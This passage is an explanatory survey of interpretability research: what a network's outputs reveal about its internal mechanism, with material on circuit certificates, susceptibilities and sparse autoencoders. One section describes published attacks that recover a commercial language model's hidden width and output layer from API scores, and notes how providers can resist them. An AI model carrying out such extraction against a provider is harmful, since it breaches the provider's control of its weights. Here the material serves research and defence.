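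Kumar and colleagues' main example is a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked. The site's software made small random changes to the networks behind the chosen images, and nobody had to aim for a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved network as an ordinary layered one that computes the same function. They then trained a network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the picture by gradient descent, and the two skulls look identical.

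The two networks draw the same skull, but their hidden units differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network shows the symmetry only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular, finely detailed patterns. Changing one weight in the evolved network opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink, whereas single-weight changes in the trained network distort the picture with no obvious meaning. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation "fractured" and "entangled", and compare it to badly structured software that happens to give the right results.

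The trained network might still contain the same features in combinations of units, as in the squared networks whose units one can rotate without changing the output. Kumar and colleagues looked at the main directions of variation in each layer instead of single units, and also moved the weights in random directions, which doesn't favour any choice of units. The trained network's skull still broke up, while the evolved network's skull kept changing in meaningful ways. This makes a hidden tidy structure less likely, but a more complicated transformation might still reveal one.

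The comparison has other limits. The judgement that one set of patterns is more orderly is mostly visual. Kumar and colleagues chose which weight changes to illustrate, although they published all of them. The pictures also match only approximately. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), a follow-up that uses a Picbreeder butterfly, describes the trained network's image as nearly identical to the original, so the two networks are not strictly functionally equivalent. Still, it would be hard to infer such a large internal difference from a difference in the pictures that is too small to see.

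It isn't clear which part of Picbreeder's process produced the tidy networks. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rerun of the experiment with AI models that can interpret images in place of the human visitors. The resulting skull network was much less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but its units did not correspond neatly to features such as a mouth or eyes. The way a network was produced may therefore provide information about its internal organisation that its output doesn't.

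### Geometry that the function leaves free

Researchers often compare two networks, or a network and a brain, by checking which inputs produce similar internal activity in each. They record the hidden units' values for a set of inputs and compute how similar the values are for each pair of inputs. The resulting table is called the representational geometry. Two systems whose tables match may still compute in different ways.

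Lukas Braun and colleagues showed in 2025 that this inference can fail in both directions for two-layer linear networks, because networks can compute the same function with different geometries or different functions with the same geometry. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, extended this to networks with one hidden layer of nonlinear units. They considered weight changes that leave the function exactly the same, such as the rescalings and cancelling units described in earlier sections. These changes can only add, duplicate or scale features in the hidden layer.

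One way to measure the similarity of two inputs is to multiply their hidden values unit by unit and add the products. In a network that outputs max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂), the input (1, 1) then has a similarity of 1 to both (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying the first unit's input weight by 3 and dividing its output weight by 3 leaves the function unchanged but raises the similarity between (1, 1) and (1, 0) to 9. Adding a unit has a stronger effect, because it can make two inputs with no similarity look almost the same. If the original network gains a third unit, max(0, 5x₁ + 5x₂), with an output weight of zero, its output doesn't change, but the similarity between (1, 0) and (0, 1) rises from 0 to 25, close to each input's similarity of 26 to itself.

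Wider networks have more room for such changes. Theiss and colleagues compared a network's table with a fixed reference table, which could come from brain recordings, and asked how much the correlation between them could vary while the network's function stayed the same. For ReLU networks, the range grows with each added unit up to a limit that doesn't depend on the function. If the number of test inputs is at most one more than the number of input dimensions, which is common with images, the correlation can almost always be brought arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For ten test images, 44 units beyond the minimum are enough.

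These are statements about which networks exist, and training might never produce the extreme ones. There is some evidence that trained networks vary in milder ways. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared networks that had learned modular addition with p = 31 from different random starts. The average similarity of their first hidden layers was 0.57, on a scale where 1 means the same geometry up to rotation and overall size. He, Wang and colleagues found that a unit's random initial weights largely determine its final frequency, which may partly explain this variation.

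As in phase retrieval, a restriction can remove the ambiguity. Theiss and colleagues considered only the networks with the smallest sum of squared weights among those related by their symmetries. In the example above, the first unit's weights contribute 1 + 1 = 2 to this sum before the rescaling and 9 + 1/9 after it, so the rescaled network is excluded. The extra unit is excluded too, because it adds to the sum without affecting the output. Under certain conditions on the remaining weights, only one geometry is left, however wide the network is, and each feature's weight in that geometry reflects the feature's contribution to the function. Weight decay, a common training technique, penalises the same sum, but training with it may not reach the minimum. Theiss and colleagues don't claim that their symmetries connect all the networks that compute a given function, so the complete fibre may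 contain geometries that their analysis doesn't cover.

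## Language models: what outputs reveal and what internal measurements add

The previous section showed that adding a hidden unit with an output weight of zero can change a network's internal geometry without changing its output. Such changes are more limited in the last layer of a language model. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. If the last hidden layer has 1,000 units and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the model computes 50,000 scores from 1,000 values, and the scores generally determine those values up to a change of coordinates.

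### What the scores determine

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, proved this for two models that have the same hidden width d and give identical scores on a set of inputs. Let h(x) be the list of d values in the first model's last hidden layer for the input x, and let Λ be the readout matrix that turns these values into scores. With asterisks for the second model, there is exactly one invertible matrix G such that

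h*(x) = G·h(x) for every input x, and Λ* = Λ·G⁻¹.

The theorem requires the first model's hidden vectors to span all d dimensions. It also requires both readout matrices to have rank d, so that every direction in the hidden layer affects at least one score. A unit with an output weight of zero violates the rank condition.

For example, suppose the first model has two hidden values, p and q, and gives three tokens the scores p, q and p + q. The second model has hidden values r and q, where r = p + q, and gives the same tokens the scores r − q, q and r. If p = 3 and q = 1, the hidden values are (3, 1) in the first model and (4, 1) in the second, but both models output the scores 3, 1 and 4.

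The proof uses d tokens whose rows in the readout matrix are linearly independent. The scores of these tokens give d linear equations that determine the d hidden values in each model. Since both models give the same scores, a fixed linear map takes one model's hidden values to the other's.

G has d² entries, so two models of width 1,000 can differ in a million independent ways and still produce the same scores, if their architectures allow it. The scores therefore don't show what a single unit responds to, or which inputs have similar representations. In the example, the vectors that represent the inputs with (p, q) = (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular in the first model and 45 degrees apart in the second.

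The scores determine what a linear activation probe can find. If some weighted sum of the first model's hidden values detects a property, another weighted sum gives exactly the same result in the second model. This is not guaranteed for a probe restricted to a few chosen units or terms. Lee and Kondor demonstrated this by applying 20 random changes of coordinates to artificial 64-dimensional data. A full quadratic probe, converted algebraically to the new coordinates, reproduced its original scores almost perfectly. But a probe limited to the 50 terms that mattered most in the original coordinates did much worse than always guessing the average.

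Some interfaces return probabilities instead of scores. Adding the same number to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so one can also add the same vector to every row of the readout without affecting the probabilities. The hidden values still agree up to a linear map if the differences between the rows span all d dimensions in both models. If the readout also has biases, changing them can offset a fixed shift of all the hidden vectors, so the map between the hidden layers is affine, meaning a linear map plus a constant shift.

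Two separately trained models never have exactly the same scores, so Lee and Kondor also proved a version for approximate agreement. If the root-mean-square distance between the two models' score vectors is ε, a linear map takes one model's hidden values to the other's with a root-mean-square error of at most ε/σ, where σ is the smallest factor by which the second model's readout stretches any hidden direction. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, the bound is 0.01. If some direction barely affects the scores and σ is 0.001, the bound is 10, which may be too large to be useful. The bound is proportional to the error in the data, unlike the square-root loss of digits in phase retrieval, but a small σ can make the loss of accuracy just as severe.

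The result covers only the last hidden layer, not the circuit that computes it, because the proof recovers the hidden values by solving linear equations. Attention and nonlinear units lie between earlier layers and the scores, and models with the same scores may use them differently or have different numbers of layers. Lee and Kondor think a similar argument could work for earlier layers if someone can show how the later computation constrains their representations.

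They also tested whether probes transfer between real models whose outputs differ. They trained probes for five properties, such as toxicity and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B. They then used unlabelled text to fit a linear map between the directions these probes use and the hidden values of another company's Mistral-7B. The transferred probes scored between 0.67 and 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four of the five scored near chance when the target was a network with random weights. Separately trained models therefore seem to share some linearly readable information, although these results don't show that their whole hidden layers match.

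### Recovering an output layer from outside

The same algebra lets an outsider learn part of a model's weights. Suppose someone sends a model many prompts and records the full list of scores for each. Every list is the readout matrix times a vector of d numbers, so all the lists lie in a d-dimensional subspace, however large the vocabulary. In the example above, the third score is always the sum of the first two, so the lists lie in a plane and the hidden width must be 2.

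The number of linearly independent score lists stops growing when it reaches the hidden width, d. The subspace they span determines the readout matrix up to multiplication by an invertible d × d matrix. More prompts can't remove this ambiguity, because their scores lie in the same subspace.

Researchers have published attacks of this kind that recovered the hidden width of some production language models and, in some cases, the output layer up to a linear map, using only queries to commercial interfaces. The attack requires numerical scores or probabilities, or some way to reconstruct them. Rounding makes lists that should be dependent look slightly independent, so in practice attackers look for a sharp drop in the strength of successive directions. A provider can make the attack harder by returning fewer or coarser numbers.

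These recoveries show that outputs can reveal some of a deployed model's actual weights, despite the ambiguity theorems. But the recovered weights belong to the readout, which is the only layer whose effect on the scores is linear, and a large model has dozens of layers before it.

### The price of a claim

An auditor rarely needs all of a model's weights. They may only want to establish one claim about its mechanism, such as that two attention heads are enough to carry the answer to a certain kind of question. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He and colleagues worked out when an experiment can establish such a claim and how many trials it needs.

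An experiment can be described as a list of possible actions. Each action sets some part of the system, lets the system run and records an outcome. A mechanism θ determines the probability of every outcome of every action. To establish a claim about the mechanism, the experimenter has to rule out every mechanism that would make the claim false.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how well one trial distinguishes the true mechanism from a rival. It is the average amount by which the trial raises the logarithm of the odds in favour of the truth, and it is zero if both mechanisms give the same outcomes with the same probabilities. If the experimenter spends a share wₐ of the trials on action a, the information distance is

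D*(θ) = max over w of [ inf over θ′ of Σ wₐ·KL(Pₐ(θ) ‖ Pₐ(θ′)) ], summing over the actions a.

Pₐ(θ) is the distribution of outcomes of action a under mechanism θ, and θ′ ranges over the mechanisms under which the claim is false. The infimum corresponds to the θ′ that is hardest to rule out, and the maximum to the best division of trials, so D* is the evidence per trial against that θ′ under that division.

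A certificate is a rule that can stop the experiment at any time and assert the claim, with probability at most α of asserting it if it is false. If D* = 0, some mechanism that makes the claim false produces the same data as the true mechanism under every available action, or data arbitrarily close to it. The rule depends only on the data, so it asserts the claim equally often in both cases. It therefore asserts a true claim with probability at most α, however many trials are run.

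If D* is positive, every certificate that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs on average at least

log(1/α)/D*

trials, where log is the natural logarithm. The data must raise the log-odds by about log(1/α) against even the nearest rival, and each trial contributes at most D* on average.

For instance, suppose the claim is that an intervention succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time, and α is 5 per cent, so log(1/α) is about 3. If the true rate is 94 per cent, D* is about 0.0102 and the bound is about 290 trials. If the true rate is 91 per cent, D* is about 0.00057 and the bound is about 5,200 trials. As the true rate approaches 90 per cent, the bound grows roughly as the inverse square of the gap between them.

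He and his colleagues proved that an experimenter who starts with no knowledge of the mechanism can approach this bound by adjusting the choice of actions as data come in, but the guarantee holds only in the limit as α goes to zero. In a simulation with four candidate components, the adaptive method needed 4.65 times the bound at α = 5 per cent and came within 7 per cent of it only at an extremely small α. At ordinary error levels, real audits can need several times the minimum given by the formula.

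D* covers both uniqueness and stability, which phase retrieval treats separately. It is zero if the fibre of the true mechanism contains a mechanism for which the claim is false, and small if such a mechanism gives nearly the same data. Ambiguities that don't affect the claim don't lower D*, so a claim that two heads suffice can be certifiable even if the weights inside those heads are not identifiable.

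### Two networks that match at one delay

D* is zero for the four-unit network and the chain from the first section. Each unit in the recurrent network outputs 1 if an odd number of the other three are 1. The units are noisy, and give the correct value 78, 80, 83 and 85 per cent of the time. The input is the starting value of unit 1, and the output is that unit's value two steps later.

We can see how the output depends on the input by writing each value as +1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1. Without noise, a unit's new value is then the product of the other three. After two steps, unit 1's value is a product that contains its own starting value three times and every other starting value twice. The square of +1 or −1 is +1, so the other starting values cancel and only the input's sign remains.

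A unit that is right with probability p multiplies the average sign by 2p − 1. Each of the four units contributes one such factor, and their product is 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70 ≈ 0.155. The output therefore equals the input about 57.8 per cent of the time, whatever the other units' starting values.

In the chain, the first unit is a random coin flip after the start, and each later unit copies the one before it correctly about 69.7 per cent of the time. The input is again the starting value of unit 1, but the output is unit 3 after two steps. Each copying step multiplies the average sign by 0.394, and 0.394² is also 0.155. With only these inputs and outputs, D* is therefore zero for the claim that the recurrent network has integrated information.

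Some outcome probabilities for unit 1 of the recurrent network differ from those for the corresponding unit of the chain by 0.477 after one step and by 0.074 after three. He and colleagues proved that every recurrent network of this type has a feed-forward twin for any chosen delay. The twin has a separate copy of the units for each time step, so a four-unit network observed after 100 steps would have a twin with 404 units. The construction shows that a fixed behavioural probe can miss a mechanism completely, but it does not show that one pair of networks matches under all probes.

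Telling the networks apart takes about 17 recordings of one interior unit, assuming a sensor that misreads 10 per cent of trials. Recording all four units reduces the number of trials to about four.

Internal recordings can also be ambiguous. In a five-unit version of the parity network, suppose the experimenter cannot record two units. The hidden units then affect the recorded ones only through the product of their values of 2p − 1. Hidden units with values 0.40 and 0.80 produce the same recordings, over any length of time, as hidden units with values 0.50 and 0.64, since both products are 0.32. The toy ReLU network had the same kind of ambiguity, because only the product of its two weights affected its output.

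Setting one hidden unit to a chosen value can resolve this, much as a mask can in phase retrieval, whereas longer recordings of the same units can't. The resulting differences in outcome probabilities are small, at most 0.018 in the case that He and colleagues computed, so the experimenter would still need many trials.

### Same task, different heads

The twin networks were built to match, so He and colleagues tested whether ordinary training also produces different mechanisms for the same task. They trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read six binary digits and report after each one whether the number of 1s so far was odd. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy.

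They then measured how many hidden units carried this information. After the network had read three digits, they replaced the values of some hidden units with those from a donor run on three other digits. The network then read three more digits. The replacement succeeded if the final answer was the one for the donor's digits followed by these last three. For example, if the donor's digits were 1, 1, 0 and the last three were 0, 0, 1, the answer should be "odd" whatever the network had originally read.

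Every set of units was tested on all 512 combinations of digits. The smallest set that succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These networks give the same answers to all 64 possible sequences, so no test of their answers could reveal this difference, although their output probabilities might.

The same test works on a language model's attention heads. A standard task uses sentences such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the book to", where the next word should be "Anna". The researchers replaced the outputs of chosen heads at the last word with those from a sentence that repeated the other name, to see whether the model switched its answer. Switching the answer took three heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, but only two in each of five models with the same architecture, trained elsewhere from different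 random starts. All six models were between 98.9 and 99.8 per cent accurate.

The most informative comparison used ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small open model with 144 heads. The runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. After training, all ten models were between 91 and 99 per cent accurate on the task. One head was enough to carry the answer in two models, two heads in four models and three heads in three models. In the tenth, no pair was enough, and the smallest sufficient set the search found had five heads.

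Some of this variation depends on the 90 per cent threshold, since heads with success rates as close as 89 and 91 per cent fall on opposite sides of it. But the threshold can't explain all of the variation, because the best single head carried the answer on 99.4 per cent of prompts in one run and only 23.6 per cent in another.

The circuit also changed within a run while accuracy hardly moved. In the original run, accuracy stayed between 94 and 100 per cent from step 20,000 to the end of training at step 143,000, while the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93 per cent to 29 per cent. The smallest sufficient set of heads found ranged from one head to five and changed size twelve times between successive checkpoints.

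These results show that accuracy on a task does not determine how many heads carry the answer. The models' complete outputs might still determine it, because the ten models are not functionally equivalent. They make different mistakes and surely assign different probabilities to other text. A richer behavioural test might therefore predict which models rely on one head, but researchers would first have to discover that relationship by examining models internally. Models that use different numbers of heads may also implement the same algorithm, since several heads in one model can share the work that a single head does in another.

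### Claims certified by intervention

In the experiments above, the researchers could tabulate the results for a fixed set of prompts and check every claim against them. An auditor of a larger model usually can't do that, even with all the weights, because there are too many possible prompts to test. A claim about a circuit is therefore based on a sample of interventions.

Researchers commonly estimate a circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and compare the estimate with a threshold. Choosing the best of many candidate circuits on the same prompts favours those that scored well by chance. In the GPT-2 models, when a circuit's true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this method still accepted it 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent with 2,000.

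He and colleagues instead tested certificates on seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The models completed the task with names, recalled countries' capitals, and answered multiple-choice questions. For each model-task combination they audited, the researchers searched for small candidate sets of heads and estimated the sets' success rates in a pilot study. Before the main experiment, they registered the candidate sets, the predicted number of interventions, and claims of the form "at most k heads suffice". They then drew a new pair of prompts for every intervention and continued until the evidence was strong enough or the audit ended without a certificate.

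Of 223 claims audited, 220 were certified, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number fell within the predicted range for 89 per cent of them, and every certified set also passed its threshold on a separate sample. More interventions were needed when the success rate was closer to the threshold. Establishing that three heads were enough for recalling capitals took 100 interventions in a model where the chosen set succeeded on 98.3 per cent of validation prompts. A similar claim took 14,093 in a model where the success rate was 90.7 per cent.

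Showing that a small circuit exists takes less computation than showing that no smaller one does, because the first requires only one set of heads that works, while the second requires evidence against every smaller set. Ruling out every one-head circuit took about a thousand interventions per model, and ruling out every pair took between 100,000 and 300,000. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the two results together established the exact size of the smallest circuit. For recalling capitals, that size was two heads in the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in the Qwen models with 0.5 and 3 billion, even though all three models answered almost every question correctly.

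Finding the candidates through searches and pilot studies took about 8 million interventions, compared with 340,000 for the 220 certificates. A certificate can be valid even if the search was unreliable, because only evidence gathered after the search counts.

A certificate of this kind establishes that, on a stated range of prompts, giving some set of heads another prompt's values at the last word changes the answer accordingly. It doesn't show what the heads compute or how the information reached them, so this circuit could have many interpretations, as one circuit did in tiny networks. Still, these are claims about internal causes that task accuracy alone could not have established. The experiments succeeded because they addressed a narrower question than "what is the mechanism?" and used a measurement that bears on it.

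### Measuring responses to changes in the data

Replacing a head's values shows what happens when that head receives different information. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced another internal measurement, the susceptibility, which describes how a component would respond to a slight change in the training data. Physicists similarly study a material by applying a weak magnetic field and measuring the material's response.

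Suppose that a certain token y became slightly more common after a certain context x. Retraining the model on the new data would be expensive, but a standard result from statistical physics makes it unnecessary. To first order, one can compute the response from random variation in the original system. For a component C, such as an attention head, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L].

L is the model's average loss, which is lower when the model predicts text better, and ℓ_xy is its loss on the token y in the context x. φ_C is the increase in average loss when only the weights in C change. To estimate the covariance, the researchers repeatedly make small random changes to the component's weights and record the losses each time. They favour changes that keep the average loss low and the weights close to their trained values.

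Suppose that three such samples raise the average loss by 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and raise the loss on one token by 0, 0.1 and 0.2. The covariance is 0.0006, so the susceptibility is −0.0006. Changes that damage the head also make this token harder to predict, so the head probably helps to predict it. If the loss on another token instead falls by 0.1 and 0.2 in the last two samples, the susceptibility is about +0.0007, which suggests that the head normally suppresses that token.

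The method records only losses, which one can compute from outputs, but these outputs come from altered copies of the network, so the method requires the weights and isn't a behavioural probe. Its results can even differ between networks related by a trivial ambiguity. The toy ReLU networks (2, 1) and (1, 2) compute the same function, but raising the input weight by 0.1 changes the output for the input 3 by 0.3 in the first and 0.6 in the second. Because the sampling keeps weights within a certain distance of their trained values, such a rescaling can change the measured susceptibilities.

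Baker and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. Earlier work had found an induction circuit in this model, a group of five heads that continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "Prior Art" and later the word "Prior", the circuit predicts "Art". The researchers computed susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens from each of several data sets, arranged them in a table with one column per head, and looked for the main directions of variation.

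The first direction was nearly the same for all heads and reflected the division of text into words. It accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. The second direction accounted for only 1.8 and 0.4 per cent, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven in all four training runs the researchers examined. A third direction partly matched heads that earlier experiments had linked to closing brackets.

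This is good evidence that susceptibilities can group heads that work together, but weaker evidence that they can reveal an unknown mechanism, because the researchers already knew which heads to look for. The grouping also doesn't show how the heads pass information to one another. Baker and colleagues say that the main limitation is the quality of the sampling, and that how the sampling settings affect the estimates is poorly understood.

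Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied the method to 780,000 tokens in context, using a 14-million-parameter Pythia model, and found 510 clusters of tokens with similar susceptibilities. The clusters often depended on a token's function as well as its spelling. For example, full stops inside numbers were in a different cluster from full stops after variables, and asterisks used for multiplication were in different clusters from those used for formatting.

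About half of the clusters matched features found by sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal values as combinations of a few features from a long list. The autoencoders were trained on a larger Pythia model, so some clusters could have failed to match because the methods differed or because the models did. The clusters also remained coherent in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

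The mathematics behind the clusters limits what they can reveal about a mechanism. Gordon and colleagues write each token's susceptibility as a sum over patterns in the data. Each term is the product of two factors: the pattern's strength in that token and context, which doesn't depend on the model, and the model's response to the pattern. A cluster can therefore show that the model responds to a pattern and which heads respond most, but two models could respond similarly while processing the pattern in different ways. If the model doesn't respond to the difference between two patterns, their tokens end up close together even if a reader can easily tell the patterns apart.

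The table of susceptibilities predicts how each component responds to a change in the data. *Patterning* (2026) uses the table in reverse, starting from a desired change in internal structure and looking for a change in the training data that would produce it. This is a more demanding test than finding clusters, because training on the new data could show that the prediction was wrong.

*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that susceptibilities are averages over sampled weights near one trained model. They don't include repeated continuations of training, so they can't measure how much the actual response would vary from one continuation to the next.

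### A test with known programs

Nobody has a complete description of a language model's mechanism to check measurements against. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by measuring simple programs whose every step is known. Its main examples are finite automata, which read a string one symbol at a time and move between a few internal states according to a table of rules.

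The task was to accept a string, written either in As and Bs or in 0s and 1s, if it contained an A or a 0. Each automaton had a starting state, an accepting state, a rejecting state and two intermediate states. In one automaton, which the researchers called path-separable, accepted strings passed only through the first intermediate state and rejected strings only through the second. Another automaton accepted and rejected the same strings, but its accepted strings could pass through both intermediate states.

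To define small changes to such a program, they gave each rule some probability of sending the automaton to a different state from the one in its table. They could then compute how the loss varies near the original program and arrange the susceptibilities in a matrix, with a row for each input string and a column for each rule.

They proved that path separation limits the rank of parts of this matrix. The block formed by the rows for accepted strings and the columns for rules on the rejecting side has rank at most 2, meaning that every row is a combination of the same two rows. The same holds for rejected strings and rules on the accepting side. A second theorem concerns symmetry. If swapping A with 0 and B with 1, and perhaps the two intermediate states with each other, leaves the program unchanged, then under certain conditions the corresponding swap of rows and columns leaves the matrix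 unchanged.

The first theorem shows that path-separable programs have low-rank blocks, but an observer needs the converse, that low-rank blocks imply a path-separable program. Snikkers and colleagues found that the converse also held in numerical experiments on 38,019 automata that gave the right answers on a finite set of test strings. The path-separable automata formed a large cluster of their own. No one has proved the converse for other programs.

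In this case, an internal measurement distinguishes programs that testing their answers cannot tell apart, and the researchers could check the result against the programs themselves. However, the theorems cover only two properties of a program and do not show that the matrix determines the whole program. The measurement also requires the program's table of rules or, for a language model, its weights. It therefore helps an auditor who has the model but cannot read its mechanism, but not one who can only send it prompts.

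## Whether trained networks meet the conditions of the theorems

Fourier magnitudes determine almost every image if the observer knows the image's support and samples finely enough. For most one-dimensional signals, the observer must also know something else, such as that the signal is sparse. Many of the theorems also cover only generic objects, not exceptional ones. Each of these four conditions has a counterpart for neural networks.

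| Condition in phase retrieval | Counterpart for a network | Does it hold for trained networks? | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support: the object is zero outside a known region | A known architecture, or a known set of active parts | The architecture is known for open models and only partly for closed ones. The active parts are rarely known in advance. | Without the architecture, outputs determine at most the function, not how the network computes it. |
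| Oversampling: enough magnitudes to fix the autocorrelation | More queries of the same kind | Observers can reach saturation for small networks but not for language models. | Below saturation, even the function is uncertain. Beyond it, more queries add nothing. |
| Sparsity: few non-zero entries | Few active features, or few non-zero weights | Only approximately and in suitable coordinates, unless training enforces it | Several different decompositions fit the same network. |
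| Generic position: the object is not exceptional | Weights typical of those a theorem covers | Often doubtful, because training produces redundant and structured weights | The theorem doesn't apply, and the weights may be easier or harder to identify. |

### A known architecture

An architecture resembles a support constraint because it excludes most connections in advance. For example, an ordinary layered network has no weights directly connecting the first layer to the third. Anyone who downloads an open model knows its architecture exactly. Users of a commercial model usually don't, although they can sometimes work out its hidden width from its output scores.

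Support constraints work best when they are tight. With a margin of three pixels, nearly every run of the hybrid input-output algorithm stalled. A network's architecture is usually a loose constraint, because a practical network has more units than its function requires. Grillo and Montúfar note that the weights of redundant units can vary without changing the function. For example, two ReLU units with the same input weights and with output weights of 0.5 and 1.5 act like one unit with an output weight of 2, and so do two with output weights of −3 and 5. Removing the spare units doesn't eliminate all the ambiguity, because many deep architectures also have an open set of weights that are ambiguous even though every unit is necessary.

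Knowing which parts of a network are active would be a tighter constraint, but observers rarely know this beforehand. Even researchers who force most of a network's weights to zero during training don't choose which ones stay non-zero. Specifying which 1,000 of a million weights are non-zero takes about 11,400 bits. Someone who knows only that a network is sparse is like a crystallographer who knows that atoms fill little of the crystal but not where they are.

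### More queries of the same kind

After a certain point, more queries to a network add no new information, as with Fourier samples. A table can show this, with a row for each input and a column for each weight. Each entry is the rate at which the output for that input changes as that weight changes. The table's rank is the number of linearly independent rows, and an architecture's functional dimension is the highest rank that any choice of weights and any finite set of inputs can produce.

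For a positive input x, the output of the toy ReLU network (2, 1) changes by x per unit of the first weight and by 2x per unit of the second, so the row for every positive input is a multiple of (1, 2). The rank stays at 1 however many positive inputs the observer tries, and the observer never learns how the factor of 2 is divided between the two weights.

In optics, this limit is easy to reach, since nine magnitudes are enough for a signal of five entries. But a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, any of which could trigger unusual behaviour. An auditor who sends more prompts therefore still learns about the function, and indirectly about the mechanism. Saturation limits what queries could achieve in principle, but auditors usually run out of time or money long before they reach it.

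A finite set of answers also constrains a network's weights much less than the complete function does. If a network has a million weights, 10,000 numerical answers give 10,000 equations, which typically leaves 990,000 directions in which the weights can move. Zhao and colleagues note that the best settings of such overparameterised networks often form high-dimensional sets, and that weight symmetries account for much of this freedom.

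### Superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as whether a text is in French. The closest counterpart of a sparse signal is a layer in which only a few features are active for any input. Researchers assume this sparsity because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer represents many more features than it has units. The features then have to share units, so one unit may respond to several unrelated features.

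Two units can hold three features if each feature has its own direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the others: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is active, the hidden values are (1, 0). The dot products of (1, 0) with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so a later layer can read the feature correctly. But when all three features are equally active, their directions add up to (0, 0), the same as when none is active, so the scheme works only if the features are rarely active together.

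An observer who sees the hidden values (0, 0) has to decide whether no features are active or three are. Assuming sparsity settles the choice, as it does in phase retrieval, but gives the wrong answer if the assumption is false.

Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Units that respond to unrelated things are common, but they can arise even when a network has enough units for all its features. Methods that look for sparse features can also find interpretable features without superposition.

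### Whether sparse autoencoders find the same features

A sparse autoencoder applies the sparsity assumption by describing hidden values with a few features from its dictionary, a long list of directions. If the assumption were enough to determine the features, two autoencoders trained on the same model should find the same dictionary, apart from the order of the features.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed that sets an autoencoder's initial weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders as well as possible and counted a pair as shared if the two features had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions, 0 perpendicular ones) in both the weights that detect a feature and the weights that write it back. For autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained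 on one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features were shared. For autoencoders with about 33,000 features, trained on the much smaller Pythia-160m, 42 per cent were shared. When they compared nine autoencoders for Pythia-160m, about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in no other.

Many of the unshared features had good explanations in plain language. For example, one run found a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in another run responded to short character groups inside longer words. So even if a feature makes sense to a reader, another run may not find it.

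In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with about 16,000 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They measured how often each feature of one run reappeared in the others. About 52 per cent reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and about 10 per cent in at most 5 per cent. Differences in models, dictionary sizes and matching rules may explain why these results look better than the earlier ones. Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which tended to respond to fragments of words or punctuation.

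The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they occupied nearly the same subspace in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, built from 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Different runs divided the same plane differently, much as different sets of squared units can compute the same sum of squares.

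Phase retrieval distinguishes two possible reasons for the disagreement between runs. Several dictionaries may fit equally well, or there may be one best dictionary that training fails to reach. Paulo and Belrose blame the second, since the training objective has many local optima. The artificial plane is evidence for the first. Longer training doesn't fully remove the disagreement in GPT-2, where the unstable share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens, but either reason could explain that result. Classical uniqueness results for dictionaries offer only limited help because, as Barez and colleagues explain, they require directions that are close to perpendicular, which is unlikely in language models.

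A stronger restriction can increase agreement while reducing reconstruction accuracy. Autoencoders with a softer sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features, but they reproduced 83 per cent of the variance in the hidden values, compared with 89 per cent for the standard type at similar sparsity.

As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few features were stable across runs, yet automatically written explanations of the features could still score well. Agreement across seeds is therefore a useful test that readable explanations can't replace. But it shows only that a method is consistent, not that the model uses the features.

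### Networks trained with sparse weights

Unlike a physicist studying a molecule, someone training a network can make it sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

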